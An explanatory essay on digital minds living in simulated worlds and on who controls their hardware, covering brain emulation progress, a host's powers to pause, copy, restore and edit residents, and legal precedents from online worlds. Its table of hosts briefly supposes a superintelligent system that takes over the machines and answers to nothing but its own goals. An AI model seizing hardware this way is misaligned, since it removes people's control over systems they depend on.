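# Who controls the hardware when digital minds live in simulated worlds

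## Digital minds, simulated worlds and the hardware beneath them

A digital mind is a mind that runs as a program on a computer. Nobody has knowingly made one, but philosophers, economists and novelists have argued for some thirty years about how such minds might live. Much of the argument is about the machines and whoever runs them.

A million people, all of them software, might live in a simulated city. They would have streets, weather, jobs and quarrels, and they would feel pleasure and pain as people with bodies do. If one operator ran the data centre that hosts the city, it could switch the city off, even if it were kind and had never interfered with anyone.

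The city is a *simulated world*, the computed environment that a digital mind perceives and acts in. Its *substrate* consists of the physical machines, their energy supply and the lowest layer of software. The operator is the *host*, meaning whoever has working control of the substrate, whether or not they legally own it. If a court ruled that the building belonged to the citizens, the operator would still be the host until someone made it hand over the passwords and the power switch. The million citizens are *residents*. Some may be *emulations*, digital minds made by copying the structure of a particular brain into software (older writers call them uploads, and the economist Robin Hanson calls them ems). Others may never have had a body. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) counts any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience as a digital mind, so a conscious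 AI system would qualify, as would a copied human.

### The layers

The bottom layer is a site with a power supply, on land that some government can reach. The site holds the machines, including processors, memory, cables and cooling. An operating system controls which programs run on them, how fast they run, and which parts of the memory each program may read or change. The next layer is the stored mind-states, files that record each resident completely enough to start the resident up again. The top layer is the world software, which computes the city, sends each resident the right sights and sounds, and determines what happens when a resident opens a door.

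Every layer depends on the ones below it, but they don't depend on it. Suppose the host gives one resident full control of a private world, where she sets the gravity, writes the laws and fits a door that no other resident can open. The door is a pattern in memory that the operating system can overwrite or copy. The operating system can also stop giving her world processor time, and her powers inside the world don't extend to the electricity supply. People who rent virtual servers today are in much the same position. They have full administrator rights on the rented machine, but the provider can pause or delete it from outside.

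Digital people do not necessarily have to depend on hardware that someone else controls. Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* (2021) describes digital people who work for outside companies over the internet and control robot bodies remotely. A resident with wages and a robot could buy and guard machines, and would then be a host. In Karnofsky's own hopeful scenario, the server remains privately owned and residents rely on the law for protection. They count as persons, and the owner needs their consent for any significant change to their world. Each starts with a prepaid contract to be run until about a century after the birth of the person they were copied from. After that, they continue to exist only if the owner chooses to run them.

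The city's million residents would need about 10^21 arithmetic operations a second, based on one working figure in Caviola and Saad's survey of about 10^15 for each mind. Estimates based on simulating individual neurons are much higher. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that a model of a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain needed the same (an illustrative assumption, since human neurons differ from those of mice), one resident would need 26 to 340 times the survey's figure, plus 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. That would fill some 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each, and the city would need several billion. Better chips and leaner models could greatly reduce these numbers. Still, the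 city's early residents would live in large industrial plants run by operators.

### Can a mind run on different hardware?

None of this matters much unless someone in the city is conscious. The substrate-independence thesis is the assumption that someone could be. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adopts the wording "mental states can supervene on any of a broad class of physical substrates". A mind supervenes on a physical system if the mind cannot differ unless something in the system differs. Under the thesis, silicon will serve as well as neurons if the system implements the right computational structures and processes. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

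The best-known argument for the thesis comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, and Karnofsky gives a short version of it. If one of your neurons were replaced with an electronic device that receives and sends the same signals, the rest of your brain would get the same input as before, so you would behave as before. The same would be true if all your neurons were replaced, one at a time. If your experience dimmed along the way, you would notice, and noticing would change your behaviour; you might remark on it. But the replacements can't change your behaviour so, according to the argument, your experience would not dim. If the network of devices were then taken out of your head and fed signals directly, it would be a digital mind.

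The argument depends mostly on the step about noticing. A doubter can reply that the set-up guarantees only that you will keep saying the same words. If the devices would produce "everything looks as vivid as ever" with or without any experience, the sentence is poor evidence of experience. John Searle made a related point in 1980 with his story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and understands none of it. Ned Block imagined the population of China passing radio messages in the pattern of a brain's neurons, and doubted that the whole system would feel anything. Anil Seth has argued more recently that consciousness may depend on being a living body that maintains itself.

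Denying the thesis allows for a being that insists it is conscious, reasons about its own consciousness as well as anyone, and is wrong. That implication is odd, but it does not settle the matter, and philosophers remain divided. In a 2020 survey of the profession that Caviola and Saad cite, the most popular answer among philosophers of mind was functionalism about consciousness, which about 36% accepted or leaned towards. Functionalism is roughly the view that a state is conscious because of what it does, whatever it is made of.

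If digital minds are not conscious, whoever hosts a simulated city cannot wrong its residents, because they have no welfare to harm. Karnofsky points out that unconscious digital copies would still do useful work and believe they were conscious, so whoever ran them would still be powerful.

Some of Caviola and Saad's participants thought brain-like (neuromorphic) chips were better candidates for consciousness than ordinary computers that simulate a brain. If only some kinds of hardware can support consciousness, a resident who moved to a cheaper host might go on talking cheerfully but feel nothing. Even on suitable hardware, a resident survives the move only if the person who arrives is the person who left. Bostrom and Shulman think that a transfer between computers can satisfy a mind's interest in survival, but somebody could accept that software can be conscious and still reject this claim.

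### How likely, and how soon

Caviola and Saad put these questions to 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 who claimed no particular expertise. The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that somebody will eventually create one. The median probabilities that this would happen by a given date were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad asked participants to count only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, which excludes many simpler systems that might feel a little.

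Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, and the differences between professions give some reason for concern. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among both digital minds researchers and AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to prove anything, but they are the group whose job is to estimate probabilities.

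*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a larger survey in which 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public gave median estimates of 25–30% that AI systems would have subjective experience by 2034. Caviola and Saad report that both groups put the chance at 50% by 2050. These results suggest that the estimates of specialists on digital minds are not very different from those of AI researchers in general. None of these people has, or could have, a track record on the question, so the figures are best read as a measure of how seriously informed people take the prospect.

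The survey's participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle (88%, against 70% for machine-learning systems), but they expected the first system with that capacity to be a machine-learning one. Asked to assume that this happened by 2040, they mostly expected companies to produce the early digital minds, and their median guess was that these minds would match the total welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. If these expectations are roughly right, the first digital minds will run on machines that a company already operates, and there will be little time to settle who should operate them.

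### How far brain emulation has come

Copied humans look further off. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches the original's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may write just like the diarist. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

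To build an emulation, researchers have to record a living animal's brain activity, map the brain's wiring after death, and turn both into a working model. The table shows the state of this work in five animals, as Zanichelli and colleagues described it in late 2025.

| Animal | Wiring map | Recording of single neurons | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a tiny worm) | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons at once | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
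| Fruit fly | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, correction under way | About 80% of the brain | Mostly single circuits, such as eye movement |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons, or 1% | Detailed patches of cortex |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny samples from patients | Human-scale runs that test the hardware |

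Mapping a brain's neurons is easier than recording their activity. Researchers can slice and image dead tissue for as long as they like, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Physical limits restrict how many neurons anyone can record at once in a living brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely hard. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer much of what each neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do.

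The fly shows how wide the gap still is. On 7 March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company says the emulation has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (the contacts between neurons), joined to a body in a physics simulator, and that a mouse will follow within two years. The brain model builds on work that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Троицкий вариант's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, explains that this earlier model takes from the brain's wiring map only which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. Its makers predicted the type of each synapse from images and gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. The model still makes testable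 predictions. When its sugar-sensing neurons are stimulated, for example, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Researchers tested the model's predictions on living flies, and some held and some failed. But at the time of The Decoder's article, Eon had not released the new part, which links the brain to the body. Without it, outsiders could hardly tell how much of the behaviour came from the wiring.

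A second wave of virtual flies followed in September 2026. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, one of the participating laboratories, announced the published map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Enthusiasts soon had the fly playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that in most of the demonstrations whose code he could find, the wiring did not carry the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on a single music track. He concludes that "we have not uploaded flies" and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious.

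The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that simulating a human brain is "likely a few decades away". Cost estimates change quickly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons recalls that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that the human labour needed to correct a mouse brain map would cost $7–21 billion, on top of $200–300 million for imaging. Two years later, he and his co-authors judged that AI tools had reduced the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre samples. Karnofsky also expects advanced AI to speed up the science, which is why he thinks emulation could come within decades.

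### Where the question came from

Novelists were the first to explore who controls the hardware. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), scanned people called Copies run on computers in the outside world, where processing power has a market price. Rich Copies live comfortably, while poor ones run slowly. The plot centers on an offer to rich Copies of a refuge that would survive any failure of the outside machines. In Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), by contrast, most characters live in polises, self-contained communities of software minds that have their own customs and run on their own machines rather than an outside owner's. The hardware of one polis, Konishi, is buried under the Siberian tundra.

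In 2001 the argument moved to transhumanist mailing lists, where people who expected to live as software debated Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario. He predicted that a friendly superintelligence would act as the operating system for all matter in human space. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) uses economics to work out how competition would affect emulations that must earn enough to pay for the computers they run on. In 2021 Karnofsky added the worry that a digital community could reset itself whenever certain things began to change.

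These writers disagree about nearly everything else, but each has to decide who controls the hardware, and what freedom and welfare that leaves for the minds that run on it but do not control it.

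## What a host can do to the minds it runs

A resident runs on a host's computers as a program with a stored state. Data centre operators already halt programs, copy files and load old backups every day without hurting anyone. If the program were also a person, the same commands would suspend that person, duplicate them or return them to an earlier state.

The table lists nine powers, what each requires, and the closest thing anyone can do to a person with a body. Some of the comparisons are poor because nothing close exists.

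| Power | What the host does to the machine | Nearest power over a biological person | Understanding of the mind needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the program, and perhaps deletes its state | Killing, or a coma if the state remains | None |
| Pause | Withholds processor time for a while | General anaesthesia | None |
| Slow down or speed up | Gives the program less or more processor time | None | None |
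| Copy | Duplicates the stored state | None (a clone shares genes but not memories) | None |
| Restore | Loads an old state over the present one | Drug-induced amnesia | None |
| Isolate | Blocks messages to and from the resident | Solitary confinement | None |
| Deceive | Feeds false data to the resident's senses | Censorship, forged letters, a stage set | Little |
| Read | Inspects the state and works out its meaning | Surveillance, interrogation | A great deal, for private thoughts |
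| Edit | Changes parts of the state | Drugs, brain surgery, indoctrination | A great deal, if the change is to be precise |

### What a resident would notice

A resident can't notice a pause or a stop while it lasts, because her program must be running for her to notice anything. When a paused resident resumes, her next thought follows directly from her last. She can discover the gap only from a clock that kept running, and if the host paused the whole city, every clock inside it was paused too.

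Changes of speed are almost as hard to detect from within. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. A resident slowed to a tenth of her old speed would therefore feel normal, but news from outside would seem to arrive ten times as fast. A host can also make solitary confinement much worse by speeding up the prisoner. At a hypothetical thousand times normal speed, a week on the outside calendar would last about 19 years for the prisoner. In a 2013 talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether emulations have a right to run in real time so that they can deal with people who have bodies.

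Copying leaves no trace in the original, since reading a file does not change it. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating software can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking when the software is a mind. The copy wakes up on the thief's machine, and the original may also suffer if she earns her living from skills the thief can now sell.

Isolation is easier to spot, because her friends stop answering. The host can cover it up by deceiving her, which is less work than it sounds because its machines already compute everything she sees and hears. It can copy the whole city, friends included, and move her into the copy, so it doesn't have to script what her friends say. Everyone she meets there will be sincere, since they don't know they are in a copy either. The host then has to forge only what comes from outside the copy.

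A digital mind might notice a mistake in its world, such as a letter from a cousin that gets a family joke wrong. But the host can restore the mind to its state before it opened the letter, correct the joke and try again. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who say that the manager of such a world has "godlike powers" and therefore a god's obligations. One of the powers they mention is changing the past by going back to a save point.

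### Which powers come first

A host can stop, copy or restore an emulation without knowing any neuroscience, but reading its thoughts is harder. The host can easily log what a resident says and does. It can also save her complete state to disk, but that state is a very long list of numbers. To learn from those numbers that she plans to leave, the host would have to know how her brain encodes a plan.

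A host could easily make crude edits, such as changing one setting across the whole simulated brain, much as a drug does. Removing a resident's objection to one policy while leaving her otherwise the same would be harder, because the host would need to know how her brain stores that belief and which other beliefs depend on it. She might not notice even a clumsy edit, since she would be judging it with the altered mind. Bostrom and Shulman worry that new motives could leave a person not wanting to reverse the change that produced them. As one safeguard, they suggest letting an earlier saved state of the same mind inspect a change and veto it. That would help under an honest host, but a dishonest one could ignore the veto or edit the saved state first.

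If emulation comes from scanning brains, hosts can delete, copy and restore residents from the first day, but can edit them precisely only later. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They call this one of their weaker predictions. Residents would also benefit from a period when no host could rewrite them precisely.

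That time might be short, because an emulation is far easier to study than a brain. The physical limits on recording from living tissue don't apply to software, so a host could log every simulated neuron at every step.

A host that can copy a mind can also manipulate it without understanding how it works. Bostrom and Shulman point out that experiments on exact copies of a mind could reveal its psychological weaknesses, which an attacker could then exploit in every other copy. Suppose a host wants a resident to sign a contract. It pauses her, makes 300 copies and tries a different approach on each. If each approach has an independent 1% chance of working (again an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one copy signs is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The host then deletes the copies, resumes the original and uses the approach that worked. If the software is deterministic, so that the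 same state and inputs always produce the same outputs, she will sign too, and she will remember a persuasive conversation.

Whether the host has killed 300 people is a separate question. *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's summary of Sandberg's work, lists among his open problems what happens when someone "kills" one version of an emulation and leaves others running.

Minds built by machine learning, which Caviola and Saad's participants expected to come first, could face these threats in a different order. Developers change such systems by training them further, which requires a way to score their behaviour but not an understanding of how they work inside. Hosts could therefore edit these minds from the beginning, although they would find it hard to change one thing without affecting others.

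### One missing day

A host can restore a mind from a backup, erasing its memory of everything since. Of all the host's powers, this is the one people with bodies have least reason to think about. Suppose a host backs up every resident at midnight, and on Wednesday morning announces that residents without jobs will run at half speed. Ruth, a resident, thinks this is cruel. She works out an argument against it, makes a speech in the square and promises a neighbour that she will start a petition. Late that night the host replaces her present state with the previous midnight's backup. Ruth wakes up believing it is Wednesday morning, with no memory of the announcement, her argument or her promise.

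Ruth has lost her memories of Wednesday, including the argument and the promise. Her friends might call this a small death. That may seem too strong, because a patient who forgets the day before an operation hasn't died, even partly. But the patient's brain lived through that day and may retain a mood or a vague dislike of the surgeon, while nothing of Wednesday remains in Ruth. If a person is a continuing process, the woman who spoke in the square has ended and an earlier one has started again in her place. If a person is a pattern of memory and character, Ruth has survived with a gap. On either view, she has stopped objecting to the policy without being persuaded.

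If the host saved Wednesday's state before overwriting it, the missing day still exists as a file and somebody could restore it. But Ruth would then lose everything that had happened to her since the overwrite, unless someone had learned to merge two sets of memories.

The host can also repeat the exercise, announcing the plan in gentler words and restoring Ruth whenever she objects. Eventually she may agree and mean it, but the host has kept that answer and discarded her earlier refusals, which she can't remember. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, particularly when someone has engineered it.

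Ruth can't testify to any of this. If a court asked whether she had opposed the plan, she would honestly say no. But her neighbours heard the speech, and they will wonder why she has forgotten it and has the date wrong. To hide what it did from them, the host has to restore them too, then everyone they have talked to, and soon the whole city.

After that, any remaining evidence is outside the simulation. A friend might have a letter from Ruth on another host's machines, a power company might have a bill for an extra day's electricity, and an engineer might remember typing the command. The host can rewrite its own logs. Ruth could protect herself a little by sending a diary entry to someone outside every evening, but a host that held outgoing mail for a day could restore her and destroy that day's entry before anyone read it.

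Lists of rights for digital minds can easily leave out this case. Gizmodo's article includes a list that its author first proposed in 2010. It forbids others to shut a mind down, experiment on it or manipulate its source code against its will, and it gives the mind the right to privacy, self-determination and the choice of whether to copy itself. It does not mention restoration. Ruth's host could claim that it had kept her running, left her code alone and only returned her to an earlier state. She would have to rely on the right to self-determination, which is the vaguest on the list.

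### Hardware as a body

In a passage from *Ethics of brain emulations* that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg (2014) explains what makes all these powers possible. Anyone with access to the system can erase or change an emulation. Its body is not self-contained, its survival depends on hardware it may not control, and it can't detect illicit copying. Sandberg proposes strict privacy protection, plus either legally protecting the hardware or letting the emulation own it, "since it is in a sense their physical bodies". He adds that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant machines might help.

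Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. You are vulnerable to someone if you lack something you need to flourish, you can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. In Chomanski's version, you are less vulnerable if you have more independent suppliers, if you need the thing less, or if the supplier has less discretion. A resident whose life depends on a single unregulated host does badly on all three counts. An emulation never agreed to its position and may be in it for as long as it exists, whereas airline passengers, who also put their lives in someone else's hands, chose to board and will leave when the flight ends.

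Chomanski's closest parallel involving a biological person is a thought experiment in which a genie makes an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will let a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, grow into a child with good prospects, on the condition that Balthasar has remote control of a device hidden in the child's body. The device can alter the child's moods, intelligence and personality, or kill the child. A host has even more power over a digital mind, which it can also copy or restore to an earlier state. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but must refuse if they are sadists. In the real world, he thinks the answer depends on whether institutions can make it in people's interest to treat the vulnerable well. Some philosophers would object that the child is unfree even if Balthasar never uses the device.

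On this basis Chomanski doubts that Sandberg's protections would work. If we can't trust ordinary people with power over emulations, we can't assume that the equally ordinary people who write and enforce the protections will do better. This is a good objection to relying on a legal title, which protects a resident only as well as the courts and police enforce it. It has less force against tamper-resistant hardware. If its makers were honest and competent when they built it, such hardware could protect a resident from people who wished her harm.

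### Break-ins

An intruder who takes over the machines gets all nine powers. Bostrom and Shulman explain that many would try because an attacker who hacks a digital population could replace the residents, keep the hardware intact and take over its production. An army that massacres a human population, by contrast, also destroys the economy it might have captured. The same method would work on other systems with the same flaw, so a single attack could reach a great many minds.

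Much of Eckersley and Sandberg's analysis depends on this contest between attackers and defenders. They ask whether property rights in CPU cycles are enforceable, meaning roughly whether those who pay for processor time get to use it. They judge emulation comparatively safe if these rights can be enforced, but expect it to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. Stolen time would be worth far more than it is now, because a thief could use it to run copied workers or soldiers.

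Their conclusion about openness depends on the same condition. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, making the technology open would make it safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may make it more dangerous. When the code is published, researchers everywhere can look for flaws in it, and many groups can build emulations, so no single group gets far ahead. But anyone who steals a brain file also has the software to run it, which matters much less if the files are hard to steal.

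Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards the view that computers can be secured, so they tentatively recommend open research and free software. They also thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while processors were slower and its effects would be more gradual. Processors have improved a good deal since they wrote, so some of that benefit has gone. Their advice on openness depends on a guess about security that could be wrong, and the mistake would be hard to undo because nobody could be sure of finding every copy of a stolen mind.

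### "Lena"

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer and programmer Sam Hughes under his pen name qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first brain scan that could be run on a computer. Miguel Acevedo, the man who was scanned, gave his consent and at first decided who could use the file. Then people began to share it without asking him. He went to court, and the judges ruled that he had no right to control it. By the time of the article, users all over the world are running copies of him for routine work. They tell each new copy that it is still the early years of the technology, because it works more willingly if it believes that.

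A commenter in the online discussion *Lena by qntm* says that the story is a parable about slavery and labour rights, and that readers who argue about the technology have missed the point. That is a fair warning against treating the story as a forecast. The same commenter finds it odd that users repeat the "cooperation protocol" every time they start a copy. A real host would probably do it once and save the result, as the commenter suggests.

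Still, the story is a useful test of the remedies. Acevedo's users have little need to edit him. They copy him, start him, lie to him about the date, and stop him when the work is done, none of which takes much understanding of his brain. Sandberg's proposal that emulations own their hardware would not have saved these copies unless the law applied to every machine that could run one. It would protect an Acevedo running on his own computer, but other people could still run the file on theirs. Anyone with the file and a big enough computer is a host, so he has no single operator to petition or sue.

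### Ownership, control and authority

People often confuse three things that a host may have: legal ownership of the machines, working control of them, and authority that the residents accept. Ownership is a claim that courts recognise. Control is the practical ability to use the nine powers. A host has authority, in the sense used here, if residents think they ought to follow its decisions and would follow at least some of them without a threat.

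Control, ownership and legitimacy can each exist without the others. A burglar who takes over a data centre has control, but neither ownership nor legitimacy. A residents' cooperative might own its machines but leave the passwords with a contractor, who could then restore the cooperative's chairman to an earlier, more compliant saved state. An elected council inside a simulated city might have everyone's respect but no way to make the operator obey it. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. In their view, then, owning such a machine does not entitle someone to do whatever they like with the minds on it.

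Sandberg's proposal would give residents ownership, which helps them only if it brings control. Authority is harder to establish from outside, because a host with control can make itself appear to have it. If Ruth's host restores every objector until they all agree, it can count the votes honestly and report unanimous support. An outsider who sees only the result can't tell this city from one whose residents really were content. The outsider would also need to know whether the host could have restored or edited the people who refused.

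## Who could hold the hardware

If somebody started a city of digital minds tomorrow, it would run in a company's data centre, on some state's territory. Later, the residents might buy the machines, spread themselves across rival providers, or live under a superintelligent system that ran everything. The table compares these five hosts. Real arrangements would often mix them, since a state can give orders to a company, and a residents' cooperative may still rent its building.

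| Host | How it would get the machines | What it would want from residents | What would restrain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that rents out capacity | Builds or leases data centres, as cloud firms do now | Rent, or work it can sell | Courts, its reputation, customers who can leave |
| A state | Builds them, or takes over a company's | Taxes, labour, soldiers, obedience | Its own courts and voters, rival states |
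| The residents as joint owners | Buy them from their earnings, or receive them by gift or law | A share of the upkeep, and respect for joint decisions | Voting rules, and the fact that the owners live there |
| Many competing providers | Each buys its own | Rent at the market rate | Competition, and any law that covers them all |
| A superintelligent system | Its makers hand them over, or it takes them | Whatever its goals require | Possibly nothing except those goals |

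### Does the substrate decide everything?

Daniel Faggella heads Emerj, a market-research firm. In Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly*, he predicts that for the rest of this century the most powerful nations and organisations will compete for control of the computers that house AI and human experience. Whoever gets that control, he writes, "effectively controls human destiny". He assesses the contenders as a market analyst would, comparing the positions of infrastructure makers, AI model developers, companies that deal directly with users, governments and intergovernmental organisations. He thinks the companies that already have the users, such as Apple and Google, are best placed.

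His claim assumes that most of human life will move onto computers. He offers Japan as a preview, citing its falling birth rate, its reported million or more shut-ins, and a survey in which 30% of men and 26% of women were not looking for a relationship. This is evidence of loneliness, but it hardly shows that most people will end up living in virtual worlds, and anyone who did would still need food and have a vote. Digital minds live on computers by definition, but control of their machines would settle humanity's future only if most people had become digital, or if digital minds had come to run the economy.

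Faggella's argument also requires that one party can monopolise the hardware. He emphasises a leaked Google memo whose author argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers, which suggests that AI is hard to monopolise. But the memo was about models, and nobody can copy a chip factory or a power station the way they copy software. A would-be monopolist might control the supply of chips, or have enough force to stop anyone else from building a data centre. Nobody has yet done either for the whole world, but a resident who can't leave her host already faces a monopoly, even if ten thousand other hosts exist.

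He is least convincing on whether physical control outweighs law and force, because much of his article suggests that it doesn't. He ranks hardware makers low because he thinks they can't do much with their machines except hold them hostage. Governments have armed force, and he can imagine a defence agency taking over an AI developer and its infrastructure, most likely through a contract the developer "could not refuse". On this account, an operator keeps its machines only as long as the army allows it.

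But Faggella was thinking of people with bodies, who can take off the headset. If a million residents live in a data centre, its operator can hold them hostage, and could delete them before the police got in. A government that wanted to rescue them would have to negotiate. Whoever has the most force will probably end up with the machines, but until then whoever possesses them decides what happens to the residents. So Faggella's claim is too strong for humanity in general, but about right for the people on a particular set of machines, at least until someone stronger intervenes.

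### What operators did with online worlds

Companies have some experience of hosting populations, although so far all the members have lived outside the system. In the 1990s, services such as CompuServe and America Online divided their members into forums on topics like wine or pets, and gave each forum a system operator, or sysop. Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario takes its name from this job. Zittrain (1997) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Sysopdom* that sysops could erase or move any message and lock members out. A locked-out member received a form letter after each attempt to return. Most sysops earned little or nothing. They had "essentially absolute power" within their forums because the companies had no interest in reviewing their decisions.

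Zittrain, who was a sysop himself, thought that sysops mostly used their power well. Members who disliked one forum could go to another, and sysops vain enough to abuse their power usually also wanted a large and happy audience. Many found that a threat worked as well as a punishment. One sysop agonised over a member's anti-gay messages, which were driving others away. After asking her fellow sysops for advice, she told him to stop, partly because he could post such things elsewhere.

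Zittrain's comparison with newsgroups gives one reason for having a host at all. Newsgroups were public discussions that no one controlled. Thousands of servers passed every message around, so nobody could reliably delete one. Early users kept order by ignoring or ridiculing offenders. Then the internet filled with people who didn't care what the old members thought of them, and by 1997 advertisements and abuse had buried most of the conversation. The forums survived the same influx because someone could throw people out.

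The law also restrained sysops, but Zittrain feared that legal threats would drive out the amateurs and leave online communities to corporations with lawyers. One software company threatened to sue a sysop over two unflattering messages about its product, and he couldn't afford even to find out whether it had a case. Strict liability for anyone who hosts digital minds might likewise drive out small hosts and put more residents under the control of fewer, larger ones.

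Sysops governed conversations, but Linden Lab, the company that ran the virtual world Second Life, governed something more like a country. Users bought land for prices ranging from under $100 for a small plot to over $3,000 for a whole region, and paid a monthly fee to keep it. In *Virtual World Feudalism*, Grimmelmann (2009) argues that this was literally feudalism. A medieval tenant swore loyalty to a lord, owed him services, and relied on him for protection against intruders. Similarly, a Second Life user clicked "I agree", owed fees, and relied on Linden's software to keep trespassers out. If the user broke the rules or stopped paying, Linden could seize the land by changing a database entry. Some users bought whole regions and rented out plots under their own rules, and Linden left them to settle disputes with their tenants.

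Grimmelmann doesn't want courts to treat virtual land as ordinary property, because a developer might then be unable to remove people who spoil the world for others. He would have courts check only that the developer followed fair procedures in important cases, as Henry II of England at first corrected the failures of his lords' courts without replacing them. This is sensible for a game, and Grimmelmann limits his most hands-off advice to worlds built for play, where the stakes aren't too large. In a city of digital minds, the developer's database would contain the residents as well as the land.

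A court had already considered Linden's powers. Marc Bragg, a Pennsylvania lawyer, acquired a parcel of virtual land called Taessot in April 2006 for $300. Linden told him that he had bought it through an "exploit", took it back and froze his account, which contained other land, virtual goods and money. In those years Linden's chief executive, Philip Rosedale, was telling the press that what users had in Second Life "is real and it is yours". Bragg sued, and Linden replied that he had accepted its terms of service, which required all disputes to go to private arbitration in San Francisco.

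In *Bragg v. Linden Research, Inc.*, Judge Robreno (2007) ruled for Bragg on 30 May 2007, finding the arbitration clause unconscionable, meaning too one-sided for a court to enforce. Users could not negotiate the terms, and they had no comparable alternative because no other virtual world granted rights in land. The terms let Linden close an account "for any reason or no reason", keep the user's money on mere suspicion of fraud, and change the terms at any time. The user's only remedy was arbitration before three arbitrators, which Robreno expected to cost about $17,250 for a $75,000 dispute, with Bragg paying half of the cost in advance. The proceedings would also have been confidential, so Linden would have learned from earlier cases that its new opponents could not see.

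Robreno's ruling did not decide who owned Taessot, and the parties settled before any court did. Grimmelmann thinks Linden was probably right to suspend Bragg, given credible evidence that he had taken advantage of a bug. Linden changed its terms in September 2007, apparently because of the ruling. Duranske (2007) reports in *Linden Lab Changes Second Life Terms of Service* that the new version made small claims easier to bring but required anyone claiming more than $10,000 to file in San Francisco. American courts have since usually enforced such terms when users had a clear chance to read them. Bragg's victory did not change Linden's control of the database.

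Operators can also end a world. In 2012 the South Korean publisher NCSoft announced that it would close City of Heroes, a superhero game that had run since 2004. Players signed petitions and gathered in the game to protest, but the company switched off the servers on 30 November. In 2019 it came out that volunteers had been secretly running the game from a copy of the server software, and in 2024 NCSoft gave one volunteer group a licence. The world came back only because someone outside the company had a copy without the company's knowledge. If the copy had contained people, whoever held it might have rescued or kidnapped them, and those people would have had little say in the matter.

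All these players had bodies to go back to. When a sysop locked someone out of a wine forum, that person lost an evening's conversation. Bragg lost his virtual property, but he could sue in a court that Linden did not run. A digital resident in his position would have to prepare her lawsuit on the defendant's machines, and the defendant could pause her until the deadline had passed. Commercial pressure would also restrain the host less. Sysops behaved well partly because they couldn't create new members, but a host that can copy its most agreeable residents has less reason to care if the others are unhappy.

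### Property, persons and promises

As of 2026, the law gives digital minds almost no rights of their own. A computer belongs to whoever bought it, and copyright, trade-secret law and contracts protect the files on it for the benefit of people and companies. A program can't own property or bring a lawsuit. If someone deleted a conscious program, a court would ask who owned the file. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have reportedly passed laws that rule out legal personhood for artificial intelligence, and legislators in Ohio have reportedly proposed one. Such a ban might not cover an emulation, which is software but began as a person's brain. That would depend largely on how each statute defines artificial intelligence.

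There are ways around this, though none is very secure. An emulation whose original is still alive could run on a computer that the original owns. A group of residents could ask a company or a trust to hold machines for their benefit. In either case, a human with legal standing would have to act for the residents, who would depend on that person's honesty as well as the operator's.

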